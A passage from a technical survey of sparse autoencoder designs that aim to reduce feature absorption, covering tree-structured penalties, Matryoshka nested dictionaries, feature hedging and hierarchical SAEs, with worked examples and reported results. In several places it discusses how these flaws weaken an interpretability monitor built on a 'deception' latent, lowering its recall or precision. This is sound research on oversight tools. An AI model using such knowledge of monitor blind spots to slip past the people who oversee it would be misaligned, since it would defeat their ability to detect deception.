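where α_j is the coefficient of dictionary element j, the counterpart of a latent's activation. So "dog" may be active only if "animal" is active too. The idea has a precedent in image compression. Wavelets describe an image at several scales, from coarse to fine, and the zerotree model assumes that if a coarse coefficient is zero, all the finer ones below it are zero as well, as Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues (2011) explain in *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity*.

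One way to favour such codes is to penalize the number of subtrees that contain at least one active element, where a subtree is a node together with all its descendants. If only "dog" is active, the penalty is two, because the subtrees that start at "dog" and at "animal" both contain it. The penalty is still two if "animal" is active as well. Switching "animal" off therefore doesn't reduce the penalty, whereas it would reduce an ordinary count of active elements from two to one.

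A count is difficult to minimise, so the practical version measures how much activity each subtree contains:

Ω(α) = Σ_g ω_g ‖α_g‖

Here α_g is the list of coefficients in subtree g, and ω_g is a positive weight. The norm ‖·‖ is either the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) or the maximum norm (the largest absolute value). This penalty goes back to Zhao, Rocha and Yu (2009), in *The composite absolute penalties family for grouped and hierarchical variable selection*. For one parent and one child with equal weights, it is

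Ω = ‖(α_parent, α_child)‖ + |α_child|

Suppose the child is at 1 and the parent at 0. With the L2 norm, raising the parent to 0.1 increases the first term from 1 to √1.01, or about 1.005. This adds 0.005 to the penalty, compared with 0.1 under an L1 penalty. With the maximum norm, the penalty doesn't increase until the parent exceeds the child. But if the child is at 0, raising the parent to 0.1 adds the full 0.1 under either norm. Zhao and colleagues prove that, once the child is active, the slope of the penalty with respect to the parent is zero when the parent is at zero. The parent will then almost always become active, since any improvement in fit from a small enough first step outweighs the added penalty. The child has no such advantage, because its own term penalizes it whether or not the parent is active.

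They developed the penalty for regression, where the hierarchy consists of main effects and interactions. A model of crop yields, for example, might include the product of rainfall and fertiliser only if it also includes rainfall and fertiliser separately. In simulations with 10 main effects, 45 possible interactions and 121 observations, they compared the penalty with the Lasso, which is regression with an L1 penalty. When the data had no real interactions, the L2 version had an error of 1.48, compared with 3.37 for the Lasso. When the interactions were very strong, the Lasso did better, with an error of 11.5 compared with 12.0 for the L2 version and 26.1 for the maximum norm. The hierarchical penalty implicitly assumes that interactions have smaller effects than the main effects they combine, which was false in the simulations with very strong interactions.

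### Shrinking a code from the leaves to the root

The subtrees overlap, so each coefficient appears in the terms of all its ancestors, which makes the penalty awkward to minimise. The main result of Jenatton and colleagues is a fast and exact way to handle it. Their method alternates between two steps. The first changes the code to reduce the reconstruction error, ignoring the penalty, and produces a vector u. The second, called the proximal operator, replaces u with the vector v that minimises

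½‖u − v‖² + λΩ(v)

Under an L1 penalty, the proximal operator moves every coefficient toward zero by λ and stops at zero. For a single group with an L2 norm, it multiplies the whole group by 1 − λω_g/‖u_g‖, or sets the group to zero if that factor is negative. For a tree, it applies this group step once to each subtree, from the leaves up to the root.

Suppose the first step gives "animal" 0.7, "dog" 3.4 and "cat" 0.5, and that λ and all the weights are 1.

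1. The "dog" subtree contains only "dog", which falls from 3.4 to 2.4.
2. The "cat" subtree contains only "cat", which falls from 0.5 to 0.
3. The "animal" subtree now holds (0.7, 2.4, 0), whose length is √(0.49 + 5.76) = 2.5. The factor is 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6, so the result is (0.42, 1.44, 0).

An L1 penalty would have given (0, 2.4, 0), with "dog" active but "animal" inactive. If "dog" had started at 1.4, the first step would have left it at 0.4. The length of (0.7, 0.4, 0) is about 0.81, which is less than λ, so the last step would have set the whole tree to zero. The L1 penalty would have kept only "dog" active.

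With the maximum norm, the leaf steps are the same, but the root step subtracts a total of λ from the largest coefficients. That lowers "dog" to 1.4 and leaves "animal" at 0.7.

The order matters. Starting at the root in the L2 example gives about (0.50, 1.43, 0), which is not the minimum. Working upward gives the exact minimum because shrinking a large group keeps the smaller groups inside it optimal. Jenatton and colleagues prove this for the L2 and maximum norms and show that it fails for most others.

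The number of operations is at most proportional to the number of elements times the depth of the tree, and for the L2 norm it doesn't depend on the depth. One application to the 262,144 wavelet coefficients of an image took 0.013 seconds on a single processor core. Methods without a tree were seven to eight times faster, but using a tree is clearly practical.

### Trees learned from images and text

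In the wavelet case, the position of each element in the tree is known beforehand. Jenatton and colleagues also learned dictionaries from data, alternating between improving the codes and improving the dictionary. They chose only the shape of the tree and expected learning to determine which element went where. An element near the root is active whenever any element below it is, so positions near the root suit material that many inputs share.

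The tree for natural images had 151 elements: a root with ten children, then three more levels with two children per parent. After training on 50,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the elements near the root mostly showed gradual changes in brightness, and those near the leaves showed finer detail.

To test reconstruction, they trained tree-structured and flat dictionaries on smaller patches, then used them to fill in hidden pixels in new patches from the visible ones. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 100.

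| Missing pixels | Flat dictionary | Tree-structured dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.3 | 18.6 |
| 60% | 26.8 | 25.7 |
| 70% | 36.7 | 35.0 |
| 80% | 50.6 | 48.0 |
| 90% | 72.1 | 65.9 |

The tree reduced the error by about 4 percent with half the pixels missing and 9 percent with 90 percent missing, so it helped most when the input held the least information. With 90 percent missing, all 13 three-level tree shapes tested also beat flat dictionaries of the same size. In a separate experiment that used fixed wavelets to remove noise from 12 standard images, replacing the L1 penalty with the L2 tree penalty reduced the squared error by a little over a fifth at a medium noise level.

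The text experiments are closer to what an SAE is for. One used the word counts of 1,714 papers from a machine learning conference as inputs and a tree of 13 topics as the dictionary. The root contained stop words such as "the" and "of", and the topics below it corresponded to fields such as neuroscience, optimisation and learning theory.

The "stop words" root is active for nearly every paper because every paper uses common words. It is not a broader concept that contains neuroscience, though the tree is still a sensible way to organise the papers. The root resembles the false parent that Cao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. A tree penalty encourages a parent element to be active alongside its children, whatever they represent, so high coverage in a dictionary trained this way would be weak evidence that one concept contains another.

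Jenatton and colleagues also used the codes to classify 1,425 postings from two online discussion groups, one about atheism and one about religion. The tree-structured codes were about as accurate as flat sparse codes, but their topics were easier to read. Both kinds of code were more accurate than three other standard ways of compressing the text. A classifier that used all 13,312 words directly was the most accurate, at 90.9 percent.

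### The cost of absorption under a tree penalty

These experiments predate the study of absorption, but the penalty is easy to apply to the parent-child example that explained it. Suppose both concepts are present with a strength of 1, their directions are at right angles, all decoder columns have length one and the reconstruction is perfect. As before, δ is the degree of absorption. The parent latent's activity is then f_A = 1 − δ, and the child latent's is f_B = √(1 + δ²). With equal weights, the three penalties are

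L1: f_A + f_B

tree with L2 norms: √(f_A² + f_B²) + f_B

tree with maximum norms: max(f_A, f_B) + f_B

On inputs that contain only the parent, all three equal 1 for any δ, so which dictionary has the lowest penalty depends on the inputs that contain both concepts.

| Penalty | No absorption (δ = 0) | Full absorption (δ = 1) | Lowest cost | Parent latent's activity at lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
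| L1 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 at δ = 1 | 0 |
| Tree, L2 norms | 2.41 | 2.83 | 2.30 at δ ≈ 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Tree, maximum norms | 2.00 | 2.83 | 2.00 at δ = 0 | 1.00 |

Both tree penalties are higher for full absorption than for none, whereas L1 is lower. With L2 norms, however, the penalty is lowest at soft absorption, where the parent latent still fires but at about two thirds of its normal strength. Doubling the weight on the child's own term lowers the best δ to about 0.22, but no increase in that weight brings it to zero, because the first small amount of absorption always reduces the parent's activity by more than it increases the child's.

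The maximum norm removes absorption in this example because the child is as strong as the parent. If the parent has a strength of 2 and the child 1, the parent latent sets the maximum, so the penalty falls as the child latent takes over some of the parent's direction. The penalty is lowest at δ = 0.75, where both latents have an activity of 1.25 and the parent latent has lost more than a third of its strength. In measurements of real concepts, what a child adds to its parent is on average about 0.96 times as long as the parent, and at that ratio the parent latent would lose only about 4 percent. But strengths vary from input to input, so we can infer little from the average about cases where the parent is much stronger.

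Other penalties that favour a hierarchy do not necessarily prevent absorption. Argyriou, Baldassarre and colleagues (2011), in *A General Framework for Structured Sparsity via Proximal Optimization*, give each coefficient f_i an auxiliary number z_i and require the parent's to be at least as large as the child's. The penalty is the smallest possible value of

½ Σ_i (f_i²/z_i + z_i)

This equals the L1 penalty when the coefficients themselves follow the required order, and exceeds it when they don't. In the parent-child example, the result is 2.00 with either no absorption or full absorption, but 1.73 at δ = 0.5. The penalty would therefore favour a dictionary in which the parent latent fires at half strength.

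These comparisons assume that the latent at the parent's node represents the parent concept, but training can assign the concepts differently. Suppose that, out of 100 inputs with the parent, 80 also contain the child. With maximum norms, the intended dictionary has a total penalty of 80 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 180. In an alternative dictionary, the root latent represents parent and child together, and the lower latent represents the parent alone. The root latent fires by itself on the 80 joint inputs, with a penalty of 1.41 each. The lower latent fires by itself on the other 20, with a penalty of 2 each because it belongs to both subtrees. The total is about 153. This is full absorption with the two latents exchanged, and its penalty is lower than the intended dictionary's once the child is present in more than about 63 percent of the parent's cases. Most children are rarer than that, but a tree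 penalty does not prevent this kind of absorption when the child is very common.

### From sparse coding to SAEs

The first obstacle to using these penalties in an SAE is that someone has to choose the tree before training. If the latent for "short" is not below the latent for "starts with S", no term of the penalty connects them. Two latents in separate trees contribute f_A and f_B, as they would under L1, and full absorption again gives the lowest penalty. Learning the dictionary helps because only the shape of the tree has to be chosen in advance, not the meaning of each node, but the shape can still be wrong. Most nodes in the image trees had two or three children, and the trees had at most a few hundred elements, while "weekday" has seven children and the number for "deception" is unknown. If a node has too few places below it, the remaining children have to go elsewhere, where the penalty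 does not discourage them from absorbing their parent.

A tree also allows only one parent, so a latent for forged invoices below "deception" can still absorb "financial crime". The penalty can be defined without a tree, as in the regression models of Zhao and colleagues, where every interaction has two parents and the term for each main effect includes all its interactions. But the fast algorithm needs a tree, because it requires any two groups to be nested or disjoint. The groups for "deception" and "financial crime" would share the forged invoice latent without either containing the other. Mairal and colleagues discuss algorithms for such overlapping groups. The method of Argyriou and colleagues also accepts general graphs, but it has to approximate the proximal operator iteratively at every step. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues,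 2026) evaluates SAEs against a graph that allows several parents.

The encoder causes a different difficulty, because it computes the code in one pass instead of optimising it for each input. For an orthogonal wavelet dictionary, one application of the proximal operator gives the exact answer. An SAE's directions overlap, so the same operation would be only the first of many steps. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs by the structural assumptions their architectures impose. Neither the simplest encoder nor TopK has a built-in assumption about which latents should be active together. Adding a tree penalty to the training loss would push the encoder toward codes that follow the tree, but it could not guarantee that the code for a particular input does.

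Even exact optimisation can break the rule when coefficients cannot be negative, as in most SAEs. If reconstruction would require a slightly negative coefficient for "animal", the constraint sets it to zero while "dog" stays active. Jenatton and colleagues note that their non-negative codes for text may violate the rule for this reason.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) encodes in more than one step, using matching pursuit, which selects one latent, subtracts its contribution from the activation and then encodes what is left. This brings an SAE closer to the older search methods, but it doesn't by itself favour the parent latent. If the dictionary contains a latent that points along the sum of the parent and child directions, matching pursuit will select that latent first on an input with both concepts at equal strength, which leaves nothing for the parent latent to encode.

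No published SAE appears to use the full subtree penalty. Cao and colleagues directly prevent a child latent from firing unless its parent does. Nguyen and colleagues use hierarchical sparse coding on image embeddings, but they start from a known hierarchy of concepts and search for a path through it.

The closest attempt with a penalty is the Exponentially Weighted Group SAE, or EWG-SAE, which Li and Ren introduce in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, a 2025 workshop paper. They blame absorption on the fact that the usual penalty is equally strong for every latent. Their SAE divides the latents into five groups, and the penalty for group k is

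λ_k = λ_base × 0.5^k

so each group has half the penalty of the one before it. The groups don't overlap and no latent has a designated parent, so this is not a tree penalty.

It could still reduce absorption. Suppose the penalty within each group is an ordinary L1 sum, and let w_A and w_B be the weights for the parent and child latents. The cost of an input with both concepts is then

w_A(1 − δ) + w_B√(1 + δ²)

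If both latents are in the same group, full absorption gives the lowest penalty, as with plain L1. If the parent's penalty weight is half the child's, the best δ is about 0.58 and the parent latent fires at 0.42. If it is a quarter of the child's, the parent latent fires at 0.74. But if the parent is in the group with the higher weight, absorption is complete. The method therefore depends on broad concepts ending up in groups with lower penalty weights than their children's groups.

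There is some reason to expect training to give parent concepts lighter penalties than their children, because a light penalty reduces the total most when it applies to latents that fire often, and a parent is at least as common as each of its children. Grandien and colleagues' version encourages the same arrangement. It has seven groups, and the lightest penalty applies to the smallest, which has only 64 of the 6,144 latents. But the order depends on how much a lighter penalty on each latent lowers the training loss, not on which concepts contain which. A common narrow concept, such as a frequent word, could take a lightly penalized place and absorb a rarer or weaker parent.

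## Nested dictionaries

Tree-structured methods change the sparsity penalty, whereas Bussmann and colleagues changed the reconstruction error. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. The idea comes from work on embeddings, where a similar loss makes the first part of a vector usable without the rest.

### A loss over prefixes

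Number the latents of a dictionary from 1 to 65,536, and let x̂_m be the reconstruction that uses only the first m of them, plus the decoder's bias. The loss is

loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖² + αL_aux, for m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536

where L_aux is a standard extra term that revives dead latents. The encoder runs once. BatchTopK chooses the active latents from the whole dictionary, and the SAE builds five reconstructions from that one code, each without the latents beyond its limit. The five errors have equal weight. A latent among the first 2,048 contributes to all five reconstructions, but one in the last block contributes only to the largest. Training therefore tends to fill the early blocks with latents that reduce the error on many inputs.

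Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first block and the "short" latent is in the last. The activation for the token "short" is d_A + d_B, where d_A is the direction for "starts with S", d_B is what the word "short" adds to it, and the two are orthogonal unit vectors. In a flat dictionary, the "starts with S" latent can stay off without adding error, because the "short" latent supplies both directions. In the nested version, the four smaller dictionaries have no "short" latent, so each has a squared error of 1 if the "starts with S" latent fires, because only d_B is missing, and 2 if it stays off, because both directions are missing.

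The exception therefore adds 4 to the loss on this token but frees one place among the active latents. For the exception to lower the total loss, the latent that takes this place would have to reduce the five errors by more than 4 in total, and a latent from the last block can reduce only one of them.

In soft absorption, the broad latent fires at 1 − δ and the "short" latent makes up the difference. This raises the error of a smaller dictionary from 1 to 1 + δ², a smaller increase than full absorption causes. With one inner dictionary and an L1 penalty on the full code, the penalty falls by about λδ, so the loss is lowest near δ = λ/2. At λ = 0.1 the broad latent fires at about 0.95, whereas in a flat dictionary any positive λ favours full absorption.

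This protection requires a boundary between the two latents. The last block has 34,816 latents, more than half of the dictionary, and if a parent and child are both in that block, the child can still absorb the parent. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing new boundaries at random for every batch, which should eventually separate almost any pair. On Gemma-2-2B the results were similar or slightly worse, so they kept the fixed sizes. Using ten blocks instead of five reduced absorption a little further, but it made the SAE's latents harder to interpret, and its reconstructions disrupted the model's predictions more.

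### Results

The first test was a toy model with 20 concepts in a tree, where a child concept appears only when its parent does. A flat SAE with 20 latents learned parent latents that switched off whenever a child was present. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent latents stayed on, and the decoder directions matched the true concepts with only small errors.

In the TinyStories model, a latent for female words had stopped firing on "Lily" and "Sue" as the dictionary grew. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept the broad latent intact and also had latents for each of the two names and for female names in general.

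For the main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. These are the results at an L0 of 40, with absorption measured by the first-letter test.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50 percent longer because of the extra reconstructions. The loss of two percentage points in variance explained is expected, since absorption lets an SAE reconstruct more with the same number of active latents. The loss may also matter little, because at higher L0s the language model predicted text about equally well from either SAE's reconstructions.

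The latents also overlapped less. A meta-SAE explained 42 percent of the variance in their decoder directions, compared with 55 percent for BatchTopK latents, as one would expect if narrow latents no longer carry their parents' directions.

One of the two kinds of test that went beyond spelling was probing with the single best latent on 35 yes-or-no tasks about professions, sentiment, languages, code and news. Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at every L0 and beat all six other designs at low L0s.

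The other was concept removal, which had two versions. In the first, a classifier learns to identify professions from biased data in which, for example, every nurse is a woman. The researchers then switch off the latents for gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession itself. In the second, they switch off the latents for one class and check that only that class's classifier gets worse. Matryoshka SAEs did considerably better than the alternatives on both. Their scores on most measures also improved or held steady as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while those of other designs often fell.

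The tenfold reduction comes from one layer of one model, and the advantage does not appear everywhere. On models trained only to play board games, Matryoshka SAEs were no better than the other designs, and somewhat worse at high L0s. In GPT-2 small, Dalili and Mahdavi found more first-letter absorption with nesting than without.

### Nesting by size and by sparsity

The dictionaries in a Matryoshka SAE differ in size, but they all draw on a code with the same sparsity limit. Smaller dictionaries use fewer active latents only as a by-product of their size. In a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents, an average of 32 latents were active on each token. The first 2,304 latents accounted for 22 of these, and each later block added two or three.

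One could instead nest the levels by sparsity. All latents would be available at every level, but the SAE would have to reconstruct the input from its single strongest latent, then from the strongest two, and so on. This would encourage absorption rather than reduce it. For "short", one latent pointing along d_A + d_B reconstructs the token perfectly, whereas a faithful pair leaves an error of 1 at the first level. Nesting by size works because it keeps the combined latent out of the smaller dictionaries.

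A Matryoshka SAE also does not connect one sparsity level to another. Bussmann and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each L0 from 20 to 320, with no mapping between their latents. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection for Alibaba's Qwen models, similarly provides separate dictionaries for L0s of 50 and 100. Someone who finds a good latent for deception at one level has to search again for a corresponding one at another.

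### Feature hedging

The main objection to nesting is that the small inner dictionaries have too few latents to avoid feature hedging. Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

Suppose that 10 percent of inputs contain a Labrador, 30 percent contain another kind of dog, and the rest contain neither. "Dog" has the direction d_A, and a Labrador adds d_B at right angles to it. The dictionary has room for only one latent, whose encoder and decoder share a direction of length one. If this direction is d_A, the latent reconstructs other dogs perfectly but has a squared error of 1 on every Labrador, for an average of 0.10 over all inputs. If it tilts to 0.96d_A + 0.29d_B, the error on other dogs rises to 0.08 but the error on Labradors falls to 0.45, and the average drops to 0.07. Minimising squared error therefore produces a latent that mixes the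 two directions, because a small error on most dogs adds less to the average than a large error on a few.

The parent latent tilts further toward the child when the child is more common. If three quarters of dogs were Labradors instead of one quarter, the best latent would be close to an equal mix of the dog and Labrador features. A higher L1 penalty doesn't help with a nested pair, because the tilted latent fires on the same inputs as a pure parent latent.

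Correlated concepts can cause hedging even when they aren't nested. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with a single latent on two positively correlated concepts. The latent learned the first concept mixed with some of the second, at least under a weak L1 penalty. When they made the correlation negative, the latent mixed in a negative amount of the second concept, and a stronger penalty didn't change this. An SAE with two latents recovered both concepts correctly in each case.

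| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Latents | both concepts have one | one concept has none |
| Relation between concepts | parent and child | any correlation |
| Broad latent's encoder | subtracts the child | adds the correlated concept, or subtracts it if the correlation is negative |
| Broad latent's decoder | unchanged | changes in the same way as the encoder |
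| Gets worse when the dictionary | grows | shrinks |

Absorption lowers a monitor's recall. Hedging between positively correlated concepts mainly lowers precision, because the latent also activates when the second concept appears alone. A "deception" latent from a small inner dictionary might activate on crime stories in which nobody deceives anyone. Hedging between negatively correlated concepts can also lower recall, because the latent activates more weakly when both are present.

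Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the loss has the same difficulty, because it has to assume that the first latent represents the parent exactly. Under that assumption, they show that a latent for a child's difference lowers the loss whenever λ is below α², the squared size of that difference. The sparsity penalty then affects only whether the dictionary also records the children, not whether it represents the parent correctly. But in their model, a first latent that must reconstruct everything alone would point along the average activation, which contains some of every child. With K equally common children, the unwanted part is α/√K times as large as the parent's, or a quarter for α = 0.5 and four children.

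To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They also trained a copy without the added latents on the same text. If the old latents had mixed in concepts that now have their own latents, their decoder directions should lose those components. Absorption can't explain such a change because it doesn't affect the parent latent's decoder. On Gemma-2-2B, the old latents shifted along the new directions more than expected from random directions at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536. The effect was much larger at 4,096 latents and below, a range that includes the 2,048-latent innermost dictionary in Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment.

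In one case study, researchers added a single latent to a dictionary, and it came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction was one for "rel", the HTML attribute that introduces these and other kinds of links. The new latent is plausibly a child of the "rel" latent.

### Rebalancing the nested losses

Absorption subtracts the child from the parent's encoder, while hedging adds it. Chanin and colleagues therefore proposed balancing the two effects by giving each nested loss its own weight β_m. Equal weights give the ordinary Matryoshka SAE, and setting every weight except the outermost to zero gives a flat SAE.

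Chanin and colleagues tried this on a parent feature with three equally common children and an inner dictionary of one latent. An inner loss weight of zero produced absorption, and training the inner latent on its own loss alone produced hedging. At a weight of 0.25, the two effects nearly cancelled and the SAE was almost perfect. They started the SAE from the correct solution, so this shows that training stays there, but not that it would get there from another starting point. The balance was less exact when the children appeared in 2, 20 and 50 percent of the parent's cases. At the best single weight, 0.17, the parent latent still hedged slightly toward the most common child and was slightly absorbed by the rarest. They suggest learning a separate weight for each latent but leave this to future work.

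On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues used nested dictionaries of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents and multiplied the loss weight by a constant at each step from the largest dictionary to the smallest. A multiplier of about 0.75, which gives weights of 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and 0.32, did better than equal weights or a flat SAE on single-latent probing, splitting and the removal of one class at a time, and it kept absorption low. Higher multipliers did better on the test with biased professions, and they could not explain why, since that test should measure much the same thing.

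Bussmann and colleagues had also tried unequal weights but rejected them because absorption got worse. They made each weight proportional to the number of latents that a block adds, so with their usual five blocks, the innermost loss would get only about a seventeenth of the outermost's weight, compared with about a third under a multiplier of 0.75. The two results are compatible if a mild discount on the inner losses helps but a steep one removes the benefit of nesting.

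The same reasoning explains why preventing the outer dictionaries from influencing the inner ones doesn't work well. In the standard version, the errors of the larger reconstructions also adjust the early latents, which pushes them toward absorption. Bussmann and colleagues blocked this influence and got less absorption at low L0s, but worse results on probing and concept removal. The post *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, which announced a set of public dictionaries, argues that a little pressure toward absorption is useful because it counteracts hedging.

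Dead latents also need separate treatment at each level. The standard auxiliary loss trains all of them on the full dictionary's reconstruction error, which is much smaller than the first block's. *SynthSAEBench* reports better results with a separate auxiliary loss for each prefix, especially at low L0.

### An order without parents

A latent's position in a Matryoshka SAE is a rough guide to its generality, because position reflects how much the latent reduces the error over all inputs. A frequent narrow concept can therefore come before a rare broad one. If deception is rare in the training text, its latent could end up in the last block beside its child latents, where nesting would not protect it.

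The order also doesn't show which latents belong together. Cao and colleagues point out that Matryoshka SAEs and other earlier hierarchical designs don't identify related pairs. If the first block has 2,048 latents, a "concealment" latent in a later block has at least 2,048 candidate parents. Researchers can search for the right parent by comparing when latents fire. Bussmann and colleagues did something similar across their separate TinyStories dictionaries, linking two latents if their activations were similar enough on the tokens where the narrower one fired. Some latents had several parents by this measure, and the researchers kept only the closest match to make the result easier to draw. But firing patterns in a Matryoshka SAE can make unrelated latents look like parent and child, as in the earlier case of two latents with a coverage of 0.98.

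### Public dictionaries

The largest release with nested training is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) published on December 19. It covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with up to about a million latents per dictionary. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team used "a version of Matryoshka loss" to reduce absorption, and that it has made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page says nested training helps to "resolve flaws", but the technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), still lists whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open question.

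Smaller releases also use nested training. *a bunch of matryoshka saes* provides dictionaries of 32,768 latents for three Gemma models, with inner levels as small as 128 to show which concepts an SAE learns first. One of these early latents responds, very noisily, to prepositions and similar words. *CFM* (2026) applies nested training to images, with 8,192 concepts in six groups. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) released a Matryoshka SAE for MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes reports on chest X-rays. Their results show that nesting alone does not make a dictionary readable. Only 288 of the SAE's 16,384 latents, or 1.8 percent, had descriptions that predicted their firing with an F1 above 0.75. Even the 61 best included seven apparent duplicates, such as two latents for a raised diaphragm.

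Judging by their descriptions, other developers have kept flat dictionaries. The overview of *Qwen-Scope* gives one width for each dictionary and no inner sizes. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares public collections by activation function, listing TopK for *Qwen-Scope* and JumpReLU for Gemma Scope 2. This comparison doesn't show whether the dictionaries are nested, because either function is compatible with a nested loss.

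An experiment with Gemma Scope 2 suggests that latents switch off for reasons other than absorption. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the latents active on a noun with and without adjectives, as in "shovel" and "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the noun's latents should stay on. Typically 20 to 60 percent of them switched off, and the losses grew with each adjective. The trends were similar in Matryoshka SAEs and other types, whereas they should have differed if absorption were the main cause. The test doesn't establish which of the lost latents represented broad concepts, so it doesn't measure recall. But it does mean that a low absorption rate doesn't guarantee that a latent will keep firing when the wording changes.

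### Latents that change between runs

Two Matryoshka SAEs trained on the same model can also learn different latents. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a stable core in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 target of 320, then scored the latents in its smallest dictionary by their estimated effect on the model's next-token predictions. They kept the smallest set that accounted for 90 percent of the total score. They then used this set's encoder directions as the fixed core of the next SAE and randomly reinitialized everything else.

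After seven rounds, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. This core was useful to the new SAEs. When Martin-Linares and Ling replaced it with a random core of the same size, the SAEs almost stopped using the core latents during training. SAEs built around the real core at six sparsity levels had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, though their latents were much harder to interpret at the lowest L0s.

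This does not show that training rediscovers the same 197 latents, because the core's encoder directions were frozen. A direction that survived a round remained useful, but a new SAE might not have found it independently. Each core latent's bias and decoder column could still change, so the latent could fire on different inputs from one SAE to the next. Little of the core carried over between rounds at L0 targets of 20 to 80, where many public dictionaries operate. The 197 latents are also only 0.3 percent of the dictionary.

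Standard scores may not reveal such differences. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), whose tests include Matryoshka SAEs, concludes that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee that features reproduce. A functional score can also reveal little about absorption. When flat BatchTopK dictionaries on Qwen3-8B were given a hundred times more training data, the score for preserving the model's predictions rose only from 0.984 to 0.989, while the absorption fraction rose from 0.026 to 0.120. An overseer who replaces a dictionary with a newly trained one would therefore have to test its "deception" latent again, even if the summary scores look the same.

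## Dictionaries with parent and child links built in

Several newer designs store the links between parent and child latents that a Matryoshka SAE leaves out. Most enforce these links with a gate that lets a child latent fire only when its parent does. The gate rules out full absorption for any linked pair, but when a parent fails to fire on an input where it should, its children can't fire either.

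### A small dictionary inside each latent

In the geometry of Park and colleagues, the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a difference, and the differences for all breeds lie in a space of only a few dimensions. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds this geometry into an architecture called the H-SAE. Each broad latent has its own direction and a small SAE that represents only the differences among its subtypes. The H-SAE processes an activation x from Gemma-2-2B, a vector of 2,304 numbers, in five steps.

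1. The encoder computes a value z_j for every top-level latent and keeps the 32 largest.
2. Each of these 32 latents adds its direction d_j to the reconstruction, scaled by z_j.
3. A matrix V_j, which belongs to latent j, reduces the activation to four numbers.
4. The latent's small SAE, g_j, encodes those four numbers with 16 sublatents and keeps only the strongest.
5. A second matrix, U_j, maps the result back to 2,304 numbers and adds it to the reconstruction.

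The whole forward pass is

x̂ = Σ_j [z_j d_j + U_j g_j(V_j x)]

where the sum runs over the 32 active latents. The training loss is the squared error of this reconstruction plus a tenth of the squared error of the top level alone, with two small extra penalties. The top-level term resembles a Matryoshka loss and discourages broad latents that only switch their sublatents on.

The small SAEs of inactive latents never run, so the hierarchy adds very little computation. With about 16,000 top-level latents, the first step takes roughly 37 million multiplications. The matrices V_j and U_j for 32 active latents add only about 0.6 million, while the dictionary gains more than 250,000 sublatents.

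Muchane and colleagues show a top-level latent that fires on words for marriage in several languages, including "nuptials", the Serbian "svadba" and the Hindi "Shaadi". It has sublatents for divorce, engagement and marriage itself, so a phrase like "after divorcing his wife" activates the marriage latent and then its divorce sublatent. This is looser than strict nesting, in which each child is a kind of its parent, and looks more like a topic with subtopics. A divorce is not a kind of marriage, and one of the strongest examples for the sublatents is a proposed tie-up involving the software company Oracle. Similarly, a top-level latent for the San Francisco Bay Area has a sublatent for Stanford, which is a part of the region.

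The H-SAE keeps only one sublatent per parent, which works for mutually exclusive concepts such as dog breeds but less well for deception. A sentence can conceal one fact and misstate another, and the H-SAE could record only one of these under a single "deception" latent. It also keeps a sublatent when none of the 16 fits. That sublatent usually fires weakly, so anyone reading it needs a threshold to screen out poor matches.

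The researchers trained their SAEs on a billion activations from Wikipedia articles in many languages. An H-SAE with 64 sublatents per parent reconstructed activations about as well as a flat TopK SAE that took four times as much compute to run. On the first-letter test, it had less absorption than flat SAEs, and its absorption grew more slowly with dictionary size. It also had fewer duplicate latents for different languages. When the researchers translated 1,000 English passages into French and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token, the two versions shared about 3.8 of them in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the flat SAE, so more than half still differed even in the H-SAE.

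In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) use a similar gated SAE on image models that already have labels for coarse concepts. They use it to search for sub-concepts such as "apple", and then for variants of those, such as "red apple". On artificial kitchen scenes, their final model detected sub-concepts with an average ROC-AUC of 0.80 and variants with 0.79. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random true case scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. The averages exclude concepts that no discovered latent matched at 0.7 or better, so they don't show how much of the hierarchy the method missed.

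### A gate on every child

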